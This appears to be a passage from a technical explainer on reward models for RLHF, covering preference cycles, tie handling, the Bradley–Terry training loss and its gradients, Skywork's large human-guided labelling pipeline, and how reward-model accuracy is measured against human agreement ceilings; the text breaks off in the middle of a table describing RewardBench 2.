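When preferences form a cycle, no set of single scores can match even the order of the pairwise results. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Scores that put A above B and B above C must put A above C, which contradicts the third result.

The best fit gives all three responses the same score. In a Bradley–Terry fit, the number of wins the scores predict for each response must match the number it had in the data. If raters compare each pair three times, every response wins two comparisons against one rival and one against the other, for a total of three out of six. Only equal scores predict three wins for every response. The fitted model therefore predicts 50 per cent for every pair, although raters prefer one response in each pair 67 per cent of the time.

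No individual has to be irrational for this to happen. Three raters with perfectly consistent rankings can produce the same cycle:

- Rater 1 ranks A first, then B, then C.
- Rater 2 ranks B first, then C, then A.
- Rater 3 ranks C first, then A, then B.

Three raters can each rank A, B and C consistently and still form a cycle when their preferences are combined, with two preferring A to B, two B to C, and two C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) proposes this kind of explanation for cycles in language models' choices, and finds that combined preferences often conceal several consistent orderings. The paper did not study human raters. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that cycles can also arise within one person if different qualities decide different comparisons.

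If each rater judges only one pair, the labels cannot distinguish these explanations. The same survey cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices are not enough to determine how a population divides into types of rater, which requires rankings of at least three responses. OpenAI collected such rankings for InstructGPT, but fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the separate pairs does not use the extra information.

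One way to represent cycles is to give each response a position instead of a score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on a general preference model of this kind. In the model's simplest form, every response is a point on a circle, and the sine of the angle from one point to another replaces the score margin. If A, B and C are evenly spaced around the circle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 70 per cent. The network still processes each response only once, whereas earlier pairwise models had to process every pair together, or 2,016 pairs for 64 candidates.

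The circle has a drawback of its own. A point beats only the points in the half of the circle ahead of it, so there is nowhere to put a fourth response that is better than A, B and C. More dimensions help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions some cycle leaves no room for a clear winner. They therefore add an ordinary score:

margin = (r_i − r_j) + a cyclic term for the pair.

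The results from Huang and colleagues do not show that cycles matter much in practice. They tested the models on RewardBench 2, which measures how often a scorer picks the best of four responses. With a small Gemma model, accuracy was 55.9 per cent for Bradley–Terry, 56.4 for the better of two circular versions and 57.6 for the combination. With a larger Llama model, the figures were 70.1, 70.1 and 71.0. Removing single components of the combined model changed its average by up to 1.1 points, and sometimes raised it, so design details mattered about as much as the cyclic term. The benchmark's labels also mark some answers as right and the rest as wrong, which cannot form a cycle, so the improvement probably comes from something else. Huang and colleagues did test cycles directly, but they had constructed those cycles from ratings of different qualities.

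It is also unclear what a developer should do with a cycle. No response in it is the best, so methods that allow for cycles look for a mixture of responses that no alternative beats more than half the time. In the example, this mixture gives each response a third of the time. Equal scores allow a policy to use that mixture or any other. The Bradley–Terry model predicts votes poorly in this case, but following it does not necessarily produce an obviously worse answer.

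### Ties and slight preferences

The basic formula cannot represent a tie, and developers often discard slight preferences along with ties. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference, treated the top two as the same and discarded the rest.

Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties in 1967. Their version adds a number λ, at least 1, that sets how clearly a response must lead in order to win:

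P(i preferred to j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + λe^(r_j)).

The probability of a tie is 1 minus the probabilities of the two possible wins. With λ = 2, the response that scored 1.2 would win 53 per cent of the time, the one that scored 0.4 would win 18 per cent, and they would tie 29 per cent. Two responses with equal scores would tie a third of the time. With λ = 1, ties have zero probability and the model is the same as the original.

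Liu and colleagues object that λ is one more setting to tune, that finer grades would need more settings, and that a reward model doesn't need to predict ties. They prefer to turn each grade into a probability. A tie becomes 0.5, and "slightly better" might become 0.75. The reward model then learns to predict these probabilities instead of treating every preference as certain. This keeps the Bradley–Terry scores and uses labels that developers would otherwise throw away.

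To test the idea, they had a large reward model assign exact preference probabilities to an existing dataset, then created coarser labels from these. They trained two small models on each version and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three grades, including ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
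| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the benefit came from allowing a middle grade. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the differences were at most 0.5 points, so finer labels seem to have helped mainly with unfamiliar material. A separate experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the number of labels fixed. Making a quarter of the labels ties raised Gemma's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2 to 84.9 per cent and left Llama's almost unchanged. Training on ties alone failed, because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same score.

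These experiments avoid the hardest part, which is knowing what a person means by "slightly better". Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that it means 75 per cent of people would prefer the response, but few raters can know that. In a small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated only 58.6 per cent of their "slightly better" choices, which suggests that 75 per cent is too high. A developer could estimate the percentage by collecting several labels for some of the pairs.

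### Outcomes and decisions

A score may fit people's choices and still measure something other than what developers think. In tasks with many steps, researchers usually assume that people prefer the sequence that collects more reward. Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider where a sequence leads. In one of their examples, one car is speeding towards a wall but has not hit it yet, while another has scraped a wall but avoided a crash. Counting only the rewards so far favours the first car because it is undamaged, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

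Their alternative is regret, or how far a sequence falls short of the best possible decisions. If actions have predictable results, then

regret = value of the start − (rewards collected + value of the end),

where the value of a position is the total reward that perfect play could still earn from it. The logistic function works as before, except that the sequence with the lower regret is now the likelier choice.

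The researchers tested both accounts on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared short journeys of a delivery van on a grid. They had taught the participants the pay-offs in dollars, so the true rewards were known. On average (geometric mean), the summed-reward model assigned a probability of about 54 per cent to the participants' actual choices and the regret model about 57 per cent, where guessing would give 50. When preferences were scarce, agents trained on the regret model performed nearly optimally more often, but with larger datasets both models led to nearly optimal behaviour.

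The two accounts coincide when both sequences start in the same place, have predictable steps and run to the end. Two finished answers to one prompt meet these conditions if nothing follows them. The accounts differ for half-finished reasoning, and perhaps for open-ended chat, where a rater may prefer a clarifying question because it should lead to a better answer. An outcome reward model would then have learned to score how the conversation is expected to go as well as the text the rater saw.

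### When most responses are compared only once

Even if people's choices fit the formula perfectly, there seem to be far too few of them to estimate the scores. Sun and colleagues contrast reward models with Arena, whose dataset at one point held 1.7 million votes on 130 chatbots, or about 26,000 comparisons for each. A typical preference dataset compares each response once, so N responses have only N/2 labels. The number of comparisons needed to estimate N unrelated scores grows at least as fast as N log N. With a single label, the best fit for a pair would be an infinite margin in favour of the winner.

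Part of the solution is that the scores are related. A reward model computes each score from features of the text, so it can score a response that has never been compared with another, and a label on one answer about bread also affects the scores of similar answers. Sun and colleagues prove that a network's margins approach the true ones as labels accumulate, provided that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the true score varies smoothly with the features. The estimates are most accurate for pairs of fairly similar quality, because when almost everyone prefers the same response, a tiny change in the probability means a large change in the margin.

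They also argue that developers don't need the true margins to choose the best response, only a reward model that puts responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency. Scores of 30, 2 and 1 for the three bread answers would select the same winner as 2.1, 0.4 and −1.7. Under their assumptions, a model that nearly always agrees with the labels will also tend to match the true order. One assumption is that raters pick the better response at least half the time, and more often as the gap in quality widens. This assumption fails when most raters are fooled by a confidently stated error.

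The Bradley–Terry formula is optional if only the order of the responses matters. Sun and colleagues propose a simpler method that ignores the pairing. It labels each chosen response a winner and each rejected one a loser, trains an ordinary classifier on these labels, and uses the classifier's output as the score.

They compared the approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and responses from six language models. They used existing reward models in place of human raters and as the gold reward, the standard for checking the results. Each trained scorer then picked the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry version, and their results worsened less as label errors increased from 5 to 38 per cent. The Bradley–Terry version did better when fewer than about 10 per cent of the labels were wrong.

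Human labels may well be noisier than that, since even Lv and colleagues' experts often disagreed. But these scorers were small models that used fixed text features. Developers usually retrain the whole language model, so the classifiers' advantage might not carry over.

In the same experiments, comparisons between responses to different prompts produced better scorers than comparisons within a prompt. The benefit was largest when the responses to each prompt were of similar quality, and it mostly vanished when the researchers paired the best of ten responses with the worst. In principle, comparisons across prompts could also determine how scores for different prompts relate. However, a person may see no sensible way to decide whether a tip about bread is better than an explanation of a tax form, a problem simulated raters avoid because they can always compare two numbers.

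Best-of-N only needs the responses ranked in the right order, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores. Suppose one policy always writes answer B, and another writes A half the time and C half the time. With the original scores, the first policy averages 0.4 and the second 0.2. With scores of 30, 2 and 1, the first averages 2 and the second 15.5. An unrestricted policy would always write A in both cases, but developers usually limit how far training can move a policy from its starting point. Within that limit, two reward models that rank every response identically can train policies that behave differently.

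## Training the scorer

Training is the third step in going from a higher score to a better response, and it has to recover the scores behind the raters' choices. The formula has hardly changed since 2020, and how well training works depends mostly on the labels and the starting language model.

### From a language model to a scorer

Developers usually start with a language model already trained to follow instructions. For each token, the model computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that depends on that token and everything before it. The model's output layer turns the latest hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, this layer takes in 4,096 numbers, returns about 128,000 and has about 525 million weights. To make a reward model, developers replace the output layer with a linear layer of 4,096 weights, which multiplies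 each number in the hidden state by its own weight and adds up the results to get the score.

The new layer reads the hidden state at the last token because that is the only position where the network has processed the whole prompt and response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that BERT, an older language model, classifies text the same way but reads a special token at the start. This works because each token in BERT can draw on the text on both sides. The guide gives a range of 350 million to 70 billion parameters for reward models.

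The training loop is short:

```
function score(prompt, response):
    hidden = language_model(prompt + response)
    return dot(weights, hidden[last_token])

for each batch of labelled pairs:
    for each pair in the batch:
        margin = score(prompt, chosen) - score(prompt, rejected)
        loss = -log(sigmoid(margin))
    average the losses and compute the gradient
    update the linear layer and the language model
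```

*From Approximation to Emergence* calls this logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression is a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from a list of features. If w stands for the new weights and h for a hidden state, then

r_chosen − r_rejected = w · (h_chosen − h_rejected),

so the features are the differences between two hidden states. Ordinary logistic regression takes its features as given, whereas here training also changes the network that computes them.

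### The loss and its gradient

The loss for a pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where the logistic function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the rater's choice. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 give the first response a 69 per cent chance of being chosen, so the loss is 0.371 if the rater chose it. If the rater chose the second response, which had a 31 per cent chance, the loss is 1.171. A model that scored every response the same would have a loss of 0.693 on every pair.

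The gradient shows how strongly a pair moves the scores:

∂loss/∂r_chosen = −(1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)).

The gradients for the chosen and rejected responses have the same size and opposite signs, so each update pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the rejected response being preferred.

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Loss | Size of the push |
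|---|---|---|
| −3.8 | 3.822 | 0.978 |
| −0.8 | 1.171 | 0.690 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.310 |
| 3.8 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

The table shows that the largest gradients come from pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Their gradients are between 0.5 and 1 in size, while a tie has a gradient of 0.5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* incorrectly states that the largest gradients come from pairs with similar scores.

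Concentrating on mis-ordered pairs is efficient when the model is wrong, but it also gives wrong labels more influence. If the model scores two answers m points apart, a label that reverses its ranking pushes the scores e^m times as hard as one that matches it. For the scores 1.2 and 0.4, the ratio is 2.2. In the bread example, the useful answer A leads the history lesson C by 3.8 points, so if a careless rater prefers C, that label pushes as hard as about 45 correct labels for the same pair.

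Wrong labels shrink the fitted margin, as random answers do. If one label in ten is wrong on comparisons as clear as this one, the gradients from the correct and wrong labels cancel at a margin of about 2.2, and more training on the same kind of data will not widen it. Most pairs appear only once in the data, so a large network can reduce its loss on a wrong label by memorising incidental features of the two texts, but this does not improve its scores on new responses.

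### Rankings, strong preferences and centring

OpenAI ran into a related problem with InstructGPT. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight of the 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit after a single pass over the data, meaning it fitted the training pairs at the expense of new ones. They solved this by keeping all pairs from one ranking in the same batch and averaging their losses, so that a prompt with 36 pairs counts for no more than a prompt with six. Batching them this way also saves computation, because the network scores each of the nine responses once instead of running 72 times for 36 separate pairs.

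The basic loss ignores how strongly a rater preferred the chosen response. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a number m from the score margin, with a larger m for stronger preferences:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

With a margin of m = 3, the loss on the pair scored 1.2 and 0.4 rises from 0.371 to 2.305, even though the order is correct. Meta dropped the margin term for Llama 3 because it helped less as training scaled up.

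Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by m instead, with m = 1 for "slightly better" and m = 3 for "much better", which amounts to showing the model each strong preference three times. The two methods push about equally hard while the margin is small, but differ once the model has learned the pair. At a margin of 3.8 and m = 3, the subtracted version still pushes with a strength of 0.31, compared with 0.07 for the multiplied version. Unlike multiplication, subtraction rests on the assumption that a strong preference must show up as a margin of a certain size.

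Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA compared the methods on the same 6,766 human-labelled training pairs, starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The models trained with the plain and subtracted losses both scored 91.5 per cent on RewardBench, and the one trained with the multiplied loss scored 92.7. A model trained to predict the raters' helpfulness ratings, without any pairs, scored 93.0. Training that model further with the multiplied loss raised its score to 93.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as training uses everything the raters recorded. The differences are small, though, and come from one dataset.

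None of these losses sets the overall level of the scores. NVIDIA's best model gave the RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7. Developers who want scores around zero can subtract a constant after training. Ouyang and colleagues did this so that example responses written by people averaged zero. Developers can also add a small penalty on (r_chosen + r_rejected)² to the loss, an option available in Hugging Face's TRL library. The penalty pushes both scores in the same direction by the same amount, so it does not directly affect the margin.

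### How long to train

Training a reward model takes few updates. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) turned a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model into a reward model using about 82,000 pairs, some of them synthetic. With 256 pairs per batch, one pass through the data (an epoch) took about 320 updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 2 × 10⁻⁶. One epoch gave better results than longer training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) switched to a generative judge with 235 billion parameters, which compares every pair of responses to a prompt.

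Reward models have long usually been trained for one epoch, for fear of overfitting. To test this, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained 120 reward models with the plain loss, varying the number of epochs as well as the starting model, the data and the learning rate. Most of the benchmark offers four responses per prompt, so guessing would score 25 per cent there.

| Starting model and data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
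|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu data | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu data | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu data | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Skywork data | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Tulu data | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

A second epoch helped at the two lower learning rates and hurt at the highest, and a third epoch never gave the best average. Elsewhere in the paper, two pairs of runs with the same listed settings differ by 0.9 and 1.0 points, so the gains of 0.3 and 1.1 points in the last two rows could be chance, but the gains of about three points in the first two rows probably are not. NVIDIA's different result is consistent with these, because its model was nine times as large and was trained on less than a third as many pairs as the Tulu data contains, and both differences make memorising easier.

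### What to start from and what to train on

The same runs show how much the starting model matters. Malik and colleagues used two collections of preference data. The Tulu collection has 270,000 pairs, which GPT-4o labelled. The Skywork collection has 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. This table gives the best result for each combination:

| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
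|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 66.2 | not reported | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | not reported | not reported | 76.1 |

A model's training before it sees any preference labels can affect its score as a reward model more than its size does. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both come from the same base model, which was trained only to continue text. A reward model built directly on that base scored 64.9 with both collections. Starting from Tulu instead added 3.3 points, and starting from Llama Instruct added 7.9. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 4.0 points for Tulu and 3.3 for Llama.

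Scorers trained on the two collections were good at different things. Starting from Tulu 3 8B, a scorer trained on the Tulu data got 74.3 per cent on spotting factual errors and 71.3 per cent on recognising whether a response stays on topic, while one trained on the Skywork data got 62.9 and 93.7 per cent. Combining the collections gave a better average than using either alone for every starting model on which the researchers tried all three options. Using only part of a collection made results worse. Mathematics scores depended mainly on the starting model. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 71.6 per cent with both collections, more than the 69.9 per cent of the Llama model ten times its size.

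These are the best of several runs for each combination, chosen on the benchmark itself. The researchers also tried many more settings on Tulu 3 8B than on the others. The best scorer on a benchmark may be the wrong choice for reinforcement learning. When Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train a Tulu policy, those that started from Llama Instruct produced worse policies than lower-scoring ones that started from Tulu.

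Three of the reward models trained on deliberately reversed labels scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 per cent. The last score is far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so that model had learned from its labels to prefer the wrong responses. Reversing the labels affected scores far more than any choice of learning rate or starting model in these experiments.

### Forty million pairs

Having people check more labels is slow and expensive. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt by the developer Skywork AI to spread a small amount of careful human work over a very large dataset. The team kept the plain Bradley–Terry loss, used models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and put nearly all its effort into the data.

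Skywork collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. A language model had written the prompt, the responses or both in over 99 per cent of the pairs. Information-seeking and coding prompts made up 73 per cent.

The first stage ran for eight rounds on roughly a million pairs. Language models wrote a description of each pair that included the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, the qualities a user would want in the response, and a guideline for judging it. People then checked a small share of the pairs and corrected these descriptions. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. Skywork let them consult AI assistants but required them to make the decision themselves.

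In each round, Skywork trained a reward model on the pairs labelled by AI and tested it on the pairs verified by people. For every human-verified pair, it then looked for similar pairs in the unverified pool, with more of them where the reward model had done badly. If p is the probability that the model gave to the verified choice, the number of new pairs was

- 8, if p was 0.5 or less
- 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p was higher.

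If the first response scored 1.2 and the second 0.4, Skywork would fetch three similar pairs when people had chosen the first and eight when they had chosen the second.

A group of language models labelled the new pairs. Their prompts included up to eight similar pairs with human-verified labels as examples. Each model judged a pair several times, with the two responses in random order, and Skywork combined the judgments within each model and then across models.

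The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without any human labelling. Skywork used two filters that look for consistency:

- The best reward model from the first stage scored each pair. If it agreed with the existing label, the pair stayed in. If not, the language models judged the pair again with human-verified examples in front of them.
- Skywork trained a second reward model on human-verified pairs only. A pair passed this filter if its label agreed with that model and also with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage. About 5 million pairs got through in this way without any new labelling.

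This left 26 million pairs. Skywork trained its main models on them for one epoch, with 10,240 pairs per batch, or about 2,500 updates. Batches of 256 had worked equally well in earlier experiments, but the large batches took about 35 per cent less computation.

Fewer than 20 people worked on the labels over about nine months, spending ten seconds to five minutes on each pair. Liu and colleagues say that annotators fully verified under 500,000 pairs, less than 2 per cent of the final dataset. But they also report 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, which comes to only about 80,000 to 120,000 over nine months. At their estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents per pair, checking all 26 million by hand would have cost between $2.6 million and $18 million.

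### Quantity and quality

Skywork tested whether the filtering helped, using an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs gave no improvement over the model trained on the original small dataset. In a separate test, the team trained one reward model on each of about 40 public datasets and another on all of them combined. The model trained on the combined data had an average benchmark score of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 of the model trained on the best single dataset.

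The next table shows average benchmark scores for the first stage. "Reversed pairs" are pairs the filter had flagged as mislabeled, which Skywork put back with the chosen and rejected responses swapped.

| Training data | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, unfiltered | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus reversed pairs | 73.0 | 83.0 |
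| Filtered by AI alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered by AI alone, plus reversed pairs | 70.5 | 74.5 |

Filtering removes pairs, so more data cannot explain why the second row scores higher than the first. More data does help once the labels are good, since scores kept rising as filtered pairs accumulated. Part of that rise may come from the search for pairs that resemble the model's mistakes, because later rounds added pairs that were more useful, as well as increasing the total. Much of the improvement came from the first few hundred thousand pairs. In the final training run on the early dataset, an 8-billion-parameter model overtook the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters, after 290,000 pairs, or 1.8 per cent of the data.

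Skywork also trained an experimental model on the 26 million pairs plus pairs from the 14 million it had discarded, with their labels reversed, and this model did better still. If most of the discarded labels had been choices between responses of similar quality, reversing them should have helped little. The improvement suggests that many of the labels were wrong, though Liu and colleagues call the finding purely empirical and did not check the reversed pairs thoroughly.

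In the first round, filtering by language models without human examples raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In a further experiment, most of the benefit of human labelling came from people who had time and tools to check the responses. The model's score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 with labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses. It reached 72.1 when labellers also had the AI-written descriptions and guidelines, and 74.2 when they had search engines and AI assistants as well. Each condition used different pairs, and scores from these sets had differed by up to 0.6 points in earlier training, so the first gain of 0.4 points could be chance.

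### Whether AI labels still predict human preferences

A reward model trained on AI labels could learn to predict what language models prefer. Wang and colleagues found signs of this in an earlier Skywork model, whose training data included judgements by GPT-4. They used the harder chat questions in RewardBench to compare it with NVIDIA's best model, which had learned from human labels. The two models scored within 2.2 percentage points of each other on the three sets of questions with human labels, but the Skywork model led by 10.8 to 19.2 points on the three sets that GPT-4 had labelled. It had probably learned GPT-4's preferences as well as people's, which raised its scores on those three sets.

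The dataset comparison in the newer Skywork paper also favours human labels when the goal is to predict people's preferences. A reward model trained only on 100,000 votes from Arena predicted other Arena votes 69.4 per cent of the time, compared with 64.4 per cent for one trained on UltraFeedback, a popular dataset labelled by GPT-4. But the votes were a poor guide to almost everything else. The model trained on votes averaged 61.7 across all seven benchmarks, most of which test whether a response is correct or safe, while the one trained on UltraFeedback averaged 68.8.

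Skywork's human-guided labels did much better than either. On the company's own set of pairs judged by people, the best 8-billion-parameter model in its main series agreed with the human choice 81.2 per cent of the time, against 74.3 per cent for GPT-4o. It also predicted 77.3 per cent of Arena votes, slightly more than the 75.7 per cent for the combined language models that had done the labelling. Arena's visitors had never seen Skywork's guidelines, so this is fairly strong evidence that the reward model learned more than its AI labellers' preferences. It probably did not learn this from AI labels alone, since Skywork put all the public pairs that already had human labels into the first stage, and these may well have included Arena votes.

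The human-verified labels raise a harder question, because AI helped to make them too. Skywork had different labellers judge the verified pairs again and counted how often they reached the same answer:

| Labeller | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

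Guided language models matched the verified labels more often than unaided people did. On objective pairs, this is probably because people without tools miss factual errors and bugs. If so, the AI labels are closer to what people would say after checking. This explanation is weaker for subjective pairs, since a search engine cannot settle which of two poems is more moving. The verified labels for those pairs may partly reflect guidelines that language models wrote, which other language models would follow more easily than people would.

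Liu and colleagues acknowledge that asking people to apply set guidelines makes labels more consistent but may miss minority preferences. Their choice of pairs adds to this problem, because they prioritised objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded pairs that a person could not decide. About three-quarters of the pairs they classified were objective, and only 4.1 per cent of prompts were for creative writing. High average agreement with people on such data is therefore weak evidence of how a scorer will perform on tasks like the letter of condolence, where nobody can look up the better answer.

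Experiments are easier to control when a large reward model supplies the preference labels instead of people. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label all the training data for smaller ones with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each prompt, so even the largest covered only 1,000 prompts. Because the large model can score any response, researchers can measure exactly how well the small models recover its preferences. How well the small models predict people's choices depends on how well the large model does, which has to be tested against human labels.

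## How often scores agree with human choices

A reward model is useful only if its scores identify the preferred response in pairs it has never seen. Researchers test this by scoring new pairs and comparing the scores with labels that mark the better response. Whether the rate of agreement is good depends on how often people agree with each other. However, many popular tests use labels that no person chose.

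### Three measures of agreement

Pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the chosen response scores higher. Researchers often leave out ties, as Frick, Li and colleagues did in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024).

Rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items, usually chatbots. One ranks them by how often people preferred their responses, and the other by how often the reward model scored their responses higher. The result is 1 if the orderings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A simple version, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs of chatbots the orderings agree on minus the number they disagree on, divided by the total number of pairs.

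Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often raters choose each response. If a well-calibrated model gives one response in each of 1,000 pairs an 80 per cent chance of being preferred, raters choose that response in about 800 of the pairs.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose raters compare five pairs of responses from chatbots X, Y and Z:

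| Pair | Raters chose | Reward model 1 scored higher | Reward model 2 scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X | Y | Y |
| X and Y | Y | X | Y |
| X and Z | X | X | X |
| X and Z | X | X | X |
| Y and Z | Y | Y | Y |

Suppose also that the score margin is always 0.4 for model 1 and always 4 for model 2. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these margins into probabilities of 60 and 98 per cent.

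| Measure | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Rank correlation (Kendall's tau) | 1 | 0.33 |
| Predicted probability | 60% | 98% |

Model 1 makes two mistakes, but they cancel out. X still wins three of its four comparisons, Y two of three and Z none, the same as in the raters' choices. Model 2 makes only one mistake, but it puts Y ahead of X. Model 1 is perfectly calibrated, since it is right as often as it predicts, while model 2 is overconfident by 18 percentage points.

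Some researchers report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Model 1 scores 0.24 and model 2 scores 0.19. Model 2 does better despite being overconfident because the Brier score also improves with accuracy.

### The highest accuracy a perfect model could reach

No reward model can match every rater if the raters disagree. In Lv and colleagues' study of long research reports, two experts agreed on 71.4 per cent of pairs. Even a model that always gave the higher score to the response most experts prefer would match a randomly drawn expert only 71.4 to 82.7 per cent of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs.

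To see why, let q again stand for the more popular response's share of raters, and let d = 2q − 1 be its lead over the other response. For that pair,

- two random raters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)² = (1 + d²)/2
- the perfect model matches one random rater with probability q = (1 + d)/2.

An average agreement of 0.714 means that d² averages 0.428. The ceiling depends on the average of d, which this figure only limits.

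The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so d averages at most √0.428 = 0.654. The upper end is therefore (1 + 0.654)/2 = 82.7 per cent, which applies if raters split about 83 to 17 on every pair.

Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so d averages at least 0.428. The lower end is therefore (1 + 0.428)/2 = 71.4 per cent, which applies if raters are unanimous on 42.8 per cent of pairs and evenly split on the rest.

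A reward model that scored 72 per cent on such labels could therefore be nearly perfect or almost 11 points below the best achievable score. Telling which requires at least four raters per pair, and Lv and colleagues' study had three. If two raters agree at rate a, all three agree at rate (3a − 1)/2 however the disagreement is spread across pairs, so the third rater adds no information about the spread.

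The ceiling also depends on whether the labels are single votes or majorities. If the experts split 83 to 17 on every pair, the perfect model would match the majority of three experts 92 per cent of the time. If they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it would still match only 71.4 per cent of the time.

For *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), professional designers compared AI-generated posters, logos and other graphics on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with five designers judging each pair. The paper calculated a ceiling of 74.1 per cent, which it describes as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four.

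The formula divides the size of the majority by five, so each designer's own vote helps decide the majority they are compared with. For a 3–2 split, it gives 60 per cent. Without the designer's own vote, each of the three in the majority faces a 2–2 tie, and each of the two in the minority faces a 3–1 majority against them. If a tie counts as half right, the result is 30 per cent. Applying this correction to all the votes lowers the ceiling from 74.1 to about 60 per cent.

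The paper's own preference model, a small network trained on the designers' choices, reached 61.1 per cent. That is 13 points below the published ceiling but, by the corrected figure, about as good as one designer. The comparison with one designer slightly favours the network, because the majority of all five designers is a less noisy target than the majority of four.

With five votes per pair, the data also show how the disagreement is spread. The reported splits imply that two designers agreed 57.6 per cent of the time, so a perfect model would match one new designer between 57.6 and 69.5 per cent of the time. The table compares the actual votes with what each end of that range predicts:

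| Vote | Actual share of pairs | Same split on every pair | Unanimous or evenly split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 16.5% | 20.5% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 38.6% | 26.5% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 44.9% | 53.0% |

The votes are much closer to the pattern for an even spread, so the ceiling is probably in the upper part of the range. Preferences about text may be spread differently.

### Human votes and correct answers

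Benchmarks for reward models label responses either by recording which one a person preferred or by using a rule, an answer key or a language model to determine which one is right.

Frick and colleagues' benchmark, PPE, has one half of each kind. The human half consists of votes from Arena. The researchers sampled 50,000 votes so that 20 popular chatbots appeared equally often, then removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, keeping 16,038 votes from 6,120 people. Most of the chatbots had already been trained on human feedback, which they expected to make the responses harder to tell apart. Each pair has only one vote, so the highest agreement a reward model could reach is unknown.

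For the correctness half, the researchers took questions from five existing tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and following instructions. They had language models answer each question 32 times and marked the answers using the tests' own answer keys or programs. They dropped questions that a model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong, then paired right answers with wrong ones. They assume that expert humans would always prefer the right answer.

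RewardBench, the older and most widely used benchmark, has 2,985 prompts with two responses each. Some of its labels are preferences that people checked by hand. Others follow from how its makers built the pairs, such as working code against code with a bug, or a refusal against a harmful answer. RewardBench 2, from Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts, most of them with one right response and three wrong ones:

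| Subset | Prompts | What makes a response right |
|---|---|---|
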